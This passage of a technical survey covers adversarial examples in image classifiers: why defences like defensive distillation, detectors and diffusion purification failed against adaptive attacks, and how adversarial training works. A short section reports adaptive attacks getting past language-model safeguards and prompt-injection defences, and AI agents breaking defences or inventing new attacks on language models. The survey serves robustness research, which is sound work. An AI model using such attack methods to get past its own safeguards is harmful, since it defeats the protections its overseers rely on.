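| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

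To save computation, the ResNet-50 samples had to reach only 80% confidence. CLIP's set contains every image whose similarity to the caption is at least 0.6. Real photographs score about half that with a vague caption, so most photographs of cats fall outside the set for "a photo of a cat". The set for the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about as many dimensions as the sets for meaningful captions, and the samples for all of the captions looked like noise.

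A second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. This measure gave about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class and at least 500 for the standard network's set. The 500 is a lower bound because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) supports the low figure for photographs. It also used distances to nearest neighbours, and estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet.

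### From dimension to distance

Why should a high-dimensional set be close to every picture? Salvatore and colleagues answer with a toy model in which the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and the picture is a random point. The squared distance between two random points averages 1/6 per direction. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, the point has to travel only in the $D - d$ directions that the ellipsoid does not occupy, so the expected squared distance is

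$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the squared distance is $3{,}052/6 \approx 509$, which gives a distance of 22.6. For $d = 3{,}060$, the squared distance is $12/6 = 2$, which gives a distance of 1.4. The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker move an image by up to 1.74, which would be enough to reach the second set but not the first.

The full formula has another term, for points that lie beyond the ends of the ellipsoid:

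$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance for a full-dimensional ellipsoid was about 50, not 2. This is a distance of 7, four times what the budget allows. If every radius were 1, the formula would put a full-dimensional ellipsoid 21.6 from a typical point, almost as far as the 20-dimensional one. The participation ratio cannot distinguish these cases, because shrinking every sample towards the centre leaves it unchanged. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine distance, so they also measured distances on real networks.

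### Eighteen networks

If the account is right, robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from arbitrary pictures. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The average squared distance from a noise picture to the sample reached from it grew from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. When they started from photographs instead, the distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

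For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250, averaged over the ten classes, compared with about 10 for photographs. The ratio varied widely between classes, and this seems to affect what the samples look like. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and their samples looked recognisably like those animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples was recognisable.

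Several of the robust networks are wide residual networks like the standard one, so architecture alone does not determine the dimension. But a correlation across 18 networks does not show that a high dimension causes fragility. The other 17 come from research on making networks robust, mostly by adversarial training, which could separately raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension. None of them was trained specifically to have low-dimensional sets, so a better test would be to reduce the dimension by some other method and check whether robust accuracy rises.

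The fixed 90% threshold also excludes many of the test photographs that the robust networks classify correctly, because their confidence on those photographs is only about 60% to 70%. It excludes few for a standard network. This difference makes the robust networks' sets smaller and the climb from noise longer, which would produce some of the correlation even if robustness were unrelated to dimension. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would show how much of the correlation comes from the fixed threshold.

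*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two of the 2026 work's three authors, found a correlation in the opposite direction. It measured the same kind of set by cutting through it with random flat slices. A random line and a random plane in three-dimensional space almost always meet, because their dimensions add up to 3. Similarly, if a random slice of $k$ dimensions reliably contains a picture that the network calls a cat, the set of such pictures behaves as if it had at least $3{,}072 - k$ dimensions. The researchers drew each slice through a photograph of another class and searched it by gradient descent. For a well-trained ResNet, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts the sets above 3,000 dimensions.

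Across many wide residual networks, however, Fort and colleagues found that those with higher-dimensional sets coped better with random noise and common image corruptions. More training data and wider layers also went with higher dimension. Averaging several networks was the only change that improved accuracy while lowering the dimension. The two studies are compatible because they used different methods, and a network that resists random corruption may not resist an attacker. But a high dimension evidently does not make a network worse at handling every kind of disturbance, so whatever links it to adversarial fragility must be more specific than the size of the set.

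Fort and colleagues also give a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, but they report in the same appendix that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to at most $98/0.9^2 \approx 121$. The later figure of about 10 is therefore more credible. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise?

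The participation ratio describes the samples, which depend on where the climb starts. The basic procedure is deterministic once the starting picture is chosen, so if every run began from the same grey picture, every run would end at the same "cat". The samples would then not vary, even though the network and the set of images it accepts as a cat would be unchanged.

Random noise is the starting point that varies most evenly. Its variance is equal in all directions, so its true participation ratio is 3,072 at CIFAR-10 size. A finite sample gives a slightly lower figure. According to Chun and colleagues, the measured ratio from $N$ samples follows approximately

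$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{d_{\text{true}}}$$

when every pixel value is observed. With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, pure noise would measure about 3,063. The standard network's set measured about 3,060. At ImageNet size, a million noise pictures would measure about 130,800, and the ResNet-50's set measured just over 130,000. (CLIP's figure at that size is slightly above what the formula gives for noise, so the match there is rougher.)

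The samples from the standard network are therefore almost indistinguishable from the noise they started as. Salvatore and colleagues also report that the samples' power is spread evenly over coarse and fine detail, as in white noise, whereas photographs have far more power in coarse detail. The natural explanation is that the climb was very short. If so, the high dimension follows from the short distance. Samples that have barely changed are still noise, so their participation ratio is high. The ratio falls when a network requires larger changes before it classifies noise as a cat, because the samples then share whatever those changes have in common. This means the correlation between dimension and distance is partly built into the method.

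The short climb still shows that a standard network confidently classifies some image near almost any noise picture as a cat, just as attacks had shown for photographs. The random slices start from photographs instead of noise, so they are independent evidence that the sets are large. But the slices find a set more easily when it looks wide from the starting photograph, so like the climb, they measure closeness as well as dimension.

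Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the subject matter the same. They then trained networks of several designs at each size. Attacks needed less distortion as the resolution rose, even though each class of photographs occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images. This fits the idea that the vulnerability comes from the part of that space that photographs leave empty. The researchers leave open whether the effect comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

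### The set that people accept

The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because a network's set contains everything the network would call a cat, while the photographs are only a sample of real cats. The human equivalent would be everything a person would call a cat, which is a much larger set than the photographs. People still see a cat when a photograph has faint noise added in any direction of pixel space. The set that people accept therefore has, in the strict sense, the full number of dimensions. The same is true of any network that is both confident and robust, because its set must contain a small box of altered pictures around each photograph.

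The participation ratio largely ignores such noise. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimate that people's answers withstand random perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 30 in images with 150,528 values, where typical photographs lie about 130 apart. A distance of 130 implies a total variance of $130^2/2 = 8{,}450$, and the noise adds $30^2 = 900$. The participation ratio of the noisy photographs is then about

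$$20 \times \Big(\frac{9{,}350}{8{,}450}\Big)^2 \approx 24.$$

So faint noise alone cannot account for the difference between 20 and 130,000. Stronger noise changes the participation ratio more. If a photograph of a cat fills the middle quarter of the image and the rest is random noise, anyone would still call it a picture of a cat, but the ratio is about 590 under the same assumptions.

Gaziv and colleagues ran a similar noise experiment on people. They used a robust ResNet-50 to compute perturbations of length 30 towards a target category, then showed people each perturbed image for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine animals. People picked the target animal about 60% of the time when the starting image was a photograph and 70% of the time when it was uniform noise, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations computed on a standard network had almost no effect on people's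 choices.

In the toy model, if a random noise picture is within 30 of the set that people accept as a dog, then $(D-d)/6$ is at most 900, and $d$ is at least $150{,}528 - 5{,}400 \approx 145{,}000$. The human set would then have more dimensions than the ResNet-50's. The calculation should not be taken literally, because many of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing and the viewers had to choose one of the nine animals, which is a much weaker test than 90% confidence. But it shows how far the human figure could move from 20 if researchers measured people's sets the way they measured the networks'.

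Changing a person's answer clearly takes a larger perturbation than changing a standard network's. Standard networks fail within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which allows a perturbation length of at most 6.1, while the perturbations that changed people's answers were about five times as long. This difference in distance is much better established than the difference in dimension.

Networks that are harder to attack do not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86%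 of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not, but the result also shows that none of the four consistently matched people's choices. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

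## Defences that kept standard training and failed

Once researchers believed that standard networks were fragile, many tried to repair them without giving up ordinary training. Some changed the training labels. Others added a detector to reject suspicious pictures, or cleaned each picture before the network classified it. The reported results were often excellent, but most of these defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Those failures changed what the field accepts as evidence of robustness.

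### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its class probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these "soft" labels, which contain more information than the class alone. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They hoped soft labels would produce a smoother function, whose output changes less when an attacker alters the input.

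Their method uses a temperature $T$ in the formula that turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks use $T = 1$, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains the second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, but uses $T = 1$ to classify new images.

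Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that uses gradients to choose up to 112 pixels and sets them to an extreme value. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

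Small gradients seemed to explain the distilled network's success. Its average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 for the standard network. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become less sensitive to its input. Raising $T$ does make the probabilities less sensitive if the scores stay fixed, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this effect after $T$ returned to 1, but they called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

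Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the scores do not stay fixed. Training at $T = 100$ pushes the network to make its scores about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by $T$. They found that the summed size of the ten scores on MNIST averaged 5.8 for a standard network and 482 for a distilled one.

Suppose a network with two classes is trained until it gives the correct class a probability of 99.3% and the other class 0.7%. At temperature $T = 1$, the correct class's score must be 5 higher than the other's, because $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$. At $T = 100$, it must be 500 higher. If the defender trains at $T = 100$ and then sets $T$ back to 1, the other class's probability drops to $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The computer rounds this to zero, and the gradient vanishes.

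Dividing the scores by $T$ doesn't move the decision boundary, because the network changes its answer where the top two scores are equal, and equal scores stay equal when both are divided by $T$. If distillation makes the top score's lead over the second-highest 100 times larger, but also makes that lead shrink 100 times faster as the attacker changes the input, the boundary is as far away as before.

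Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the scores by $T$ before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against a standard network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so these results don't show that distillation makes networks weaker.

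A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented an attack that works on the scores directly. For a target class $t$ it solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big\}.$$

The second term falls to zero when the target class has the highest score, and then only the size of the perturbation matters. As in Szegedy and colleagues' attack, the attacker tries several values of $c$. Of two versions for other norms, one limits the largest change to any value and the other limits the number of changed pixels. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table shows the average size of the perturbation for a randomly chosen target class.

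| Measure of change | Images | Standard network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed | MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| Pixels changed | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates the CIFAR-10 results, where two of the three distances to an adversarial example nearly doubled. Even so, a change of 0.023 per pixel is only about 6 steps out of 255, within the usual budget of 8. A higher temperature doesn't seem to help either. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. The older attack had become steadily less successful as temperature rose.

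They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on a standard network, continuing until the wrong class's score led by a wide margin, and gave them to the distilled network. With a lead of 40, all of the examples transferred. Transfer between two standard networks needed a lead of only about 20, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They could not explain why FGSM still failed after they divided the scores by $T$.

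### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Other researchers tried to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.

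Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector read a network's inner layers and caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. The basic method was to treat the two as a single network with an extra class, "adversarial", and look for the nearest image that this network puts in the target class. The next table gives the average L2 distance the attacker needed on MNIST for four of the detectors.

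| Detector | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial examples | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to recognise adversarial examples | 2.31 |
| Check that the last hidden layer's output resembles that of training images | 3.81 |
| Check that the answer stays the same when units are switched off at random (dropout) | 3.68 |

A distance of 3.8 is large enough for people to start noticing the change. But the resemblance check did not work on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs.

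Another detector used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Adversarial MNIST digits varied more than unaltered ones along the lowest-ranked directions, because attacks had filled the blank border around each digit with faint grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it. They traced the failure to the detector's measure of uncertainty, which uses probabilities instead of scores and so gave the attack badly scaled gradients, much as distillation had. Their second attack fixed several random choices of which units to switch off and searched for an image that fooled all the resulting networks. It succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10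 it needed an average L2 distance of 1.1, five times the distance needed without the detector, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only defence that was "not completely broken" and considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

If the evaluators had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. Even an attack designed for a particular defence can fail for superficial reasons.

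Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combined defences were not significantly harder to fool than their individual components, even when designers had chosen those components to complement each other.

### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

Distillation is a case of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for it in nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed that their defences resisted white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking.

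Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network normally but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Filters such as JPEG compression return a picture close to the one they receive, so the attack could ignore them when computing the gradient. These gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still produces adversarial examples.

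Random defences need a different method of attack. One such defence resized each photograph by a random amount and padded it with a random border. Its designers had tested attacks on a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and had dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network in ten out of ten draws. Another defence switched off units at random, and averaging over ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Randomness had looked promising a year earlier, but it gave these two defences little protection.

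Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby, and its designers thought differentiating through this step was impractical. An attack that computed gradients as if the step left the picture unchanged cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

The table lists all nine defences, without any additional adversarial training where the designers had proposed it as an extra.

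| Defence | Images | Norm and budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Detection by distances to neighbouring examples | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | L2 | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 0% |
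| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 15% |

Defense-GAN, which also replaces a picture with a generated one, was a partial success. Athalye and colleagues showed that its generator can produce adversarial examples, so the defence would fail completely if it always found the generated picture nearest to the input. In practice its search is imperfect, and this happened to stop many of the attacks.

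The only two defences whose claims held up were forms of adversarial training, which changes what the network learns. The other seven mostly kept a standard network and added something around it, such as a filter on its input. A filter has to return a picture close to the one it received, or the network would start to misclassify ordinary photographs. But a standard network has adversarial examples close to nearly every picture, including filtered ones, so the attacker usually needs a different perturbation, not a much larger one. These failures are therefore good evidence that the weakness is in the trained network, though they don't prove that no added component could work.

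### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five results that suggest gradient masking. Each would be impossible or very surprising if the attack were working properly.

The most familiar sign of gradient masking is a transfer attack that lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack does. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack, but examples computed on another network reduced it to 67%. Mądry and colleagues' wide standard network showed the same sign, so masking can occur without any defence. Other signs are FGSM outperforming an attack with many steps, since the extra steps should only help, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

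The remaining signs concern the budget. An attack should succeed much more often with a much larger budget, and every time with an unlimited one, because the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. If accuracy stays at 30% when the attacker may change every pixel completely, the attack has failed to find pictures that certainly exist and would fool the model.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking, but many researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs miss some cases, particularly in defences that inject random noise. Any one of the signs is a good reason to distrust an evaluation, but their absence is only weak evidence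 that the evaluation is sound.

### What an adaptive attack requires

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defence then changes, the evaluation has to start again. They also recommend running several attacks and counting the best one for each image, as AutoAttack does.

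This advice changed how researchers tested their work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers of new defences tried an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the defences had improved as well, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen from recent major conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke them all. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended or otherwise comparable baseline model.

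All thirteen defences failed, but they were not a random sample, so the result does not give the failure rate of all published defences. Tramèr and colleagues did choose the defences before attacking them and reported every one, so they were not reporting only the ones they broke. They also sent their results to the designers of each defence. All but one team replied, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

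The original tests had often reused an attack designed for a different defence, and many optimised the wrong quantity. For example, when a detector protects a classifier, an attack that only maximises the classifier's error may keep producing pictures that the detector rejects, however well it optimises, because its loss doesn't reward getting past the detector. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

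Their own attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, included every part of the defence that they could differentiate, and added complications only when something failed. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered. Against several detectors, they altered the input until one of the network's inner layers responded to it in the same way as to a photograph of another class. For some defences, attacks without gradients worked better. No single method would have broken all thirteen defences, so they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

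They also found that adding one of these defences to adversarial training could leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. This had already happened with thermometer encoding in 2018. Its designers reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist stronger attacks.

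Developers of language models now face the same problem with text attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past most existing safeguards.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a defence against instructions hidden in a model's input. The defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of those from an adaptive attacker built to break it. The second figure is more informative, but it is still an upper bound on the defence's success rate because one language model proposed every attack.

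### Cleaning pictures with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to purify images before classification, and better image generators revived the idea. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, so that the diffusion model restores only what belongs in a natural photograph.

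*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much destroys the content of the picture. The high dimension of the inputs makes this balance harder to strike. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per colour value, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, hides the perturbation at each pixel. But a perturbation that uses the whole budget has a length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2 along the perturbation's direction. The perturbation is therefore still there, almost nine standard deviations from zero, and the defence works only if the diffusion model and the classifier are insensitive to it.

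DiffPure's designers had learned from the earlier failures. They computed gradients through the entire cleaning process and tested the defence with several strong attacks, including AutoAttack and a combination of the two methods Athalye and colleagues had used against filters and randomness. They reported much higher robust accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces, but acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use.

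Later work questioned whether these tests were strong enough. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), automated attacks that had broken most other defences failed against diffusion purification because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. All three make a defence harder to evaluate, and Athalye and colleagues had described the first and last as forms of gradient masking five years earlier. An attack designed to overcome these obstacles succeeded against the purification defences, which shows that the automated tests had overstated the defences' robustness, though not that purification has no effect.

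The 2023 re-evaluation recommended settings for both the attack and the defence. By then, however, researchers were moving to versions of the defence that use the input image to guide the diffusion model, and *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that there were still no basic recommendations for evaluating them.

### Can anyone standardise adaptive testing?

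If every defence needs its own attack, the measured robustness depends partly on who designed the attack and how hard they tried, so it is hard to compare two defences fairly. The work is also slow. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because they couldn't get the code, even after asking for it.

This complaint is reasonable when the aim is to rank many similar models, as RobustBench does with AutoAttack, but it is much weaker as a defence of a particular robustness claim. A standard test in 2015 would have given distillation an excellent score, because the usual attacks could not handle its gradients. Athalye and colleagues also see no point in limiting the attacker's computation. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another, the first is not more robust.

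Language models might reduce the work of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can break published defences by themselves. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial versions of them within a fixed budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these versions falls below half its clean accuracy.

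In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) say they built the collection by searching almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large online archive over ten years. They narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, for which Carlini and Alex Kurakin had rewritten published defences in simple code.

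The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Skill with tidy code is evidently a poor predictor of skill with research code, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises as Opus 4, at 75%, but only 13% of the real defences.

The earlier version also shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, found working one-step attacks for 13 and broke 11. It failed on the other 20 at the first step, so much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Gradient masking caused many of the later failures.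 When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. These agents date from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably break more defences. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent develop new attacks on language models. The best succeeded up to 40% of the time, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. If agents can do the same against image defences, the objection about cost will be much weaker. The results will still depend on the attacker's skill, so an agent's failure to break a defence is no better proof of robustness than a person's.

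The remaining 63% of real defences are therefore not necessarily robust, but even a perfect agent would not score 100%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so an attack must lower its accuracy below 43.57% to count as a break. AutoAttack lowers it to 44.04%, which falls just short.

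## Adversarial training and what it buys

If standard networks are fragile because their training loss covers only unaltered examples, the obvious remedy is to include altered ones. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow to use throughout the training of a large network. FGSM is cheap enough for a trainer to compute fresh adversarial examples at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and the altered image equal weight in the loss:

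$$\tfrac12\, L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big).$$

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. When the attack succeeded, the network was still 81.4% confident on average in its wrong answer.

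For logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, so the adversarial loss has a simple formula:

$$\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\Big).$$

The adversarial training loss is small only if an example's score is on the correct side of the boundary by more than the attacker's maximum shift, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. An ordinary penalty on large weights also reduces this shift, but it keeps shrinking the weights after every example has enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a small penalty of this kind left a maxout network with more than 5% error on its training set.

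### Learning to beat a single step

The 17.9% figure was measured with the same attack that generated the training examples. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD and also did badly on ordinary images. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and a network can learn to handle only those. Because FGSM computes the perturbations from the correct label, they can even reveal that label to the network.

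FGSM can also fail when a network's loss curves along the attack direction. Suppose the loss peaks at 3/255 and is low again at 8/255. FGSM steps straight to 8/255 and misses the peak, while PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near it. Training with only FGSM therefore leaves the peak out of the loss being minimised.

One-step training is still attractive because it takes little compute, and at smaller perturbation budgets FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network still resists the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided collapse in only half its runs on CIFAR-10. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The only method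 in its comparison that did better used multi-step attacks and took several times as much compute.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues started from the goal instead of a particular attack. They wanted weights for which even the worst allowed perturbation of each training image has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

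This differs from the standard training objective only in the inner maximum. If the loss is small for every allowed $\delta$, no attack within the budget can succeed on the training images. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10 the training loop was:

1. Take a random batch of photographs and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
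2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Hold the perturbed photographs fixed, calculate how their loss depends on the weights, and change the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbed photographs and repeat with a new batch.

Step 3 may not make progress, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum loss. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily.

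The table gives the results for the wide residual network whose standard version had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD computed on a standard network of the same design | 86.0% |

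White-box attacks now do more damage than transfer attacks, as they should when gradients are working. The standard network had shown the opposite pattern.

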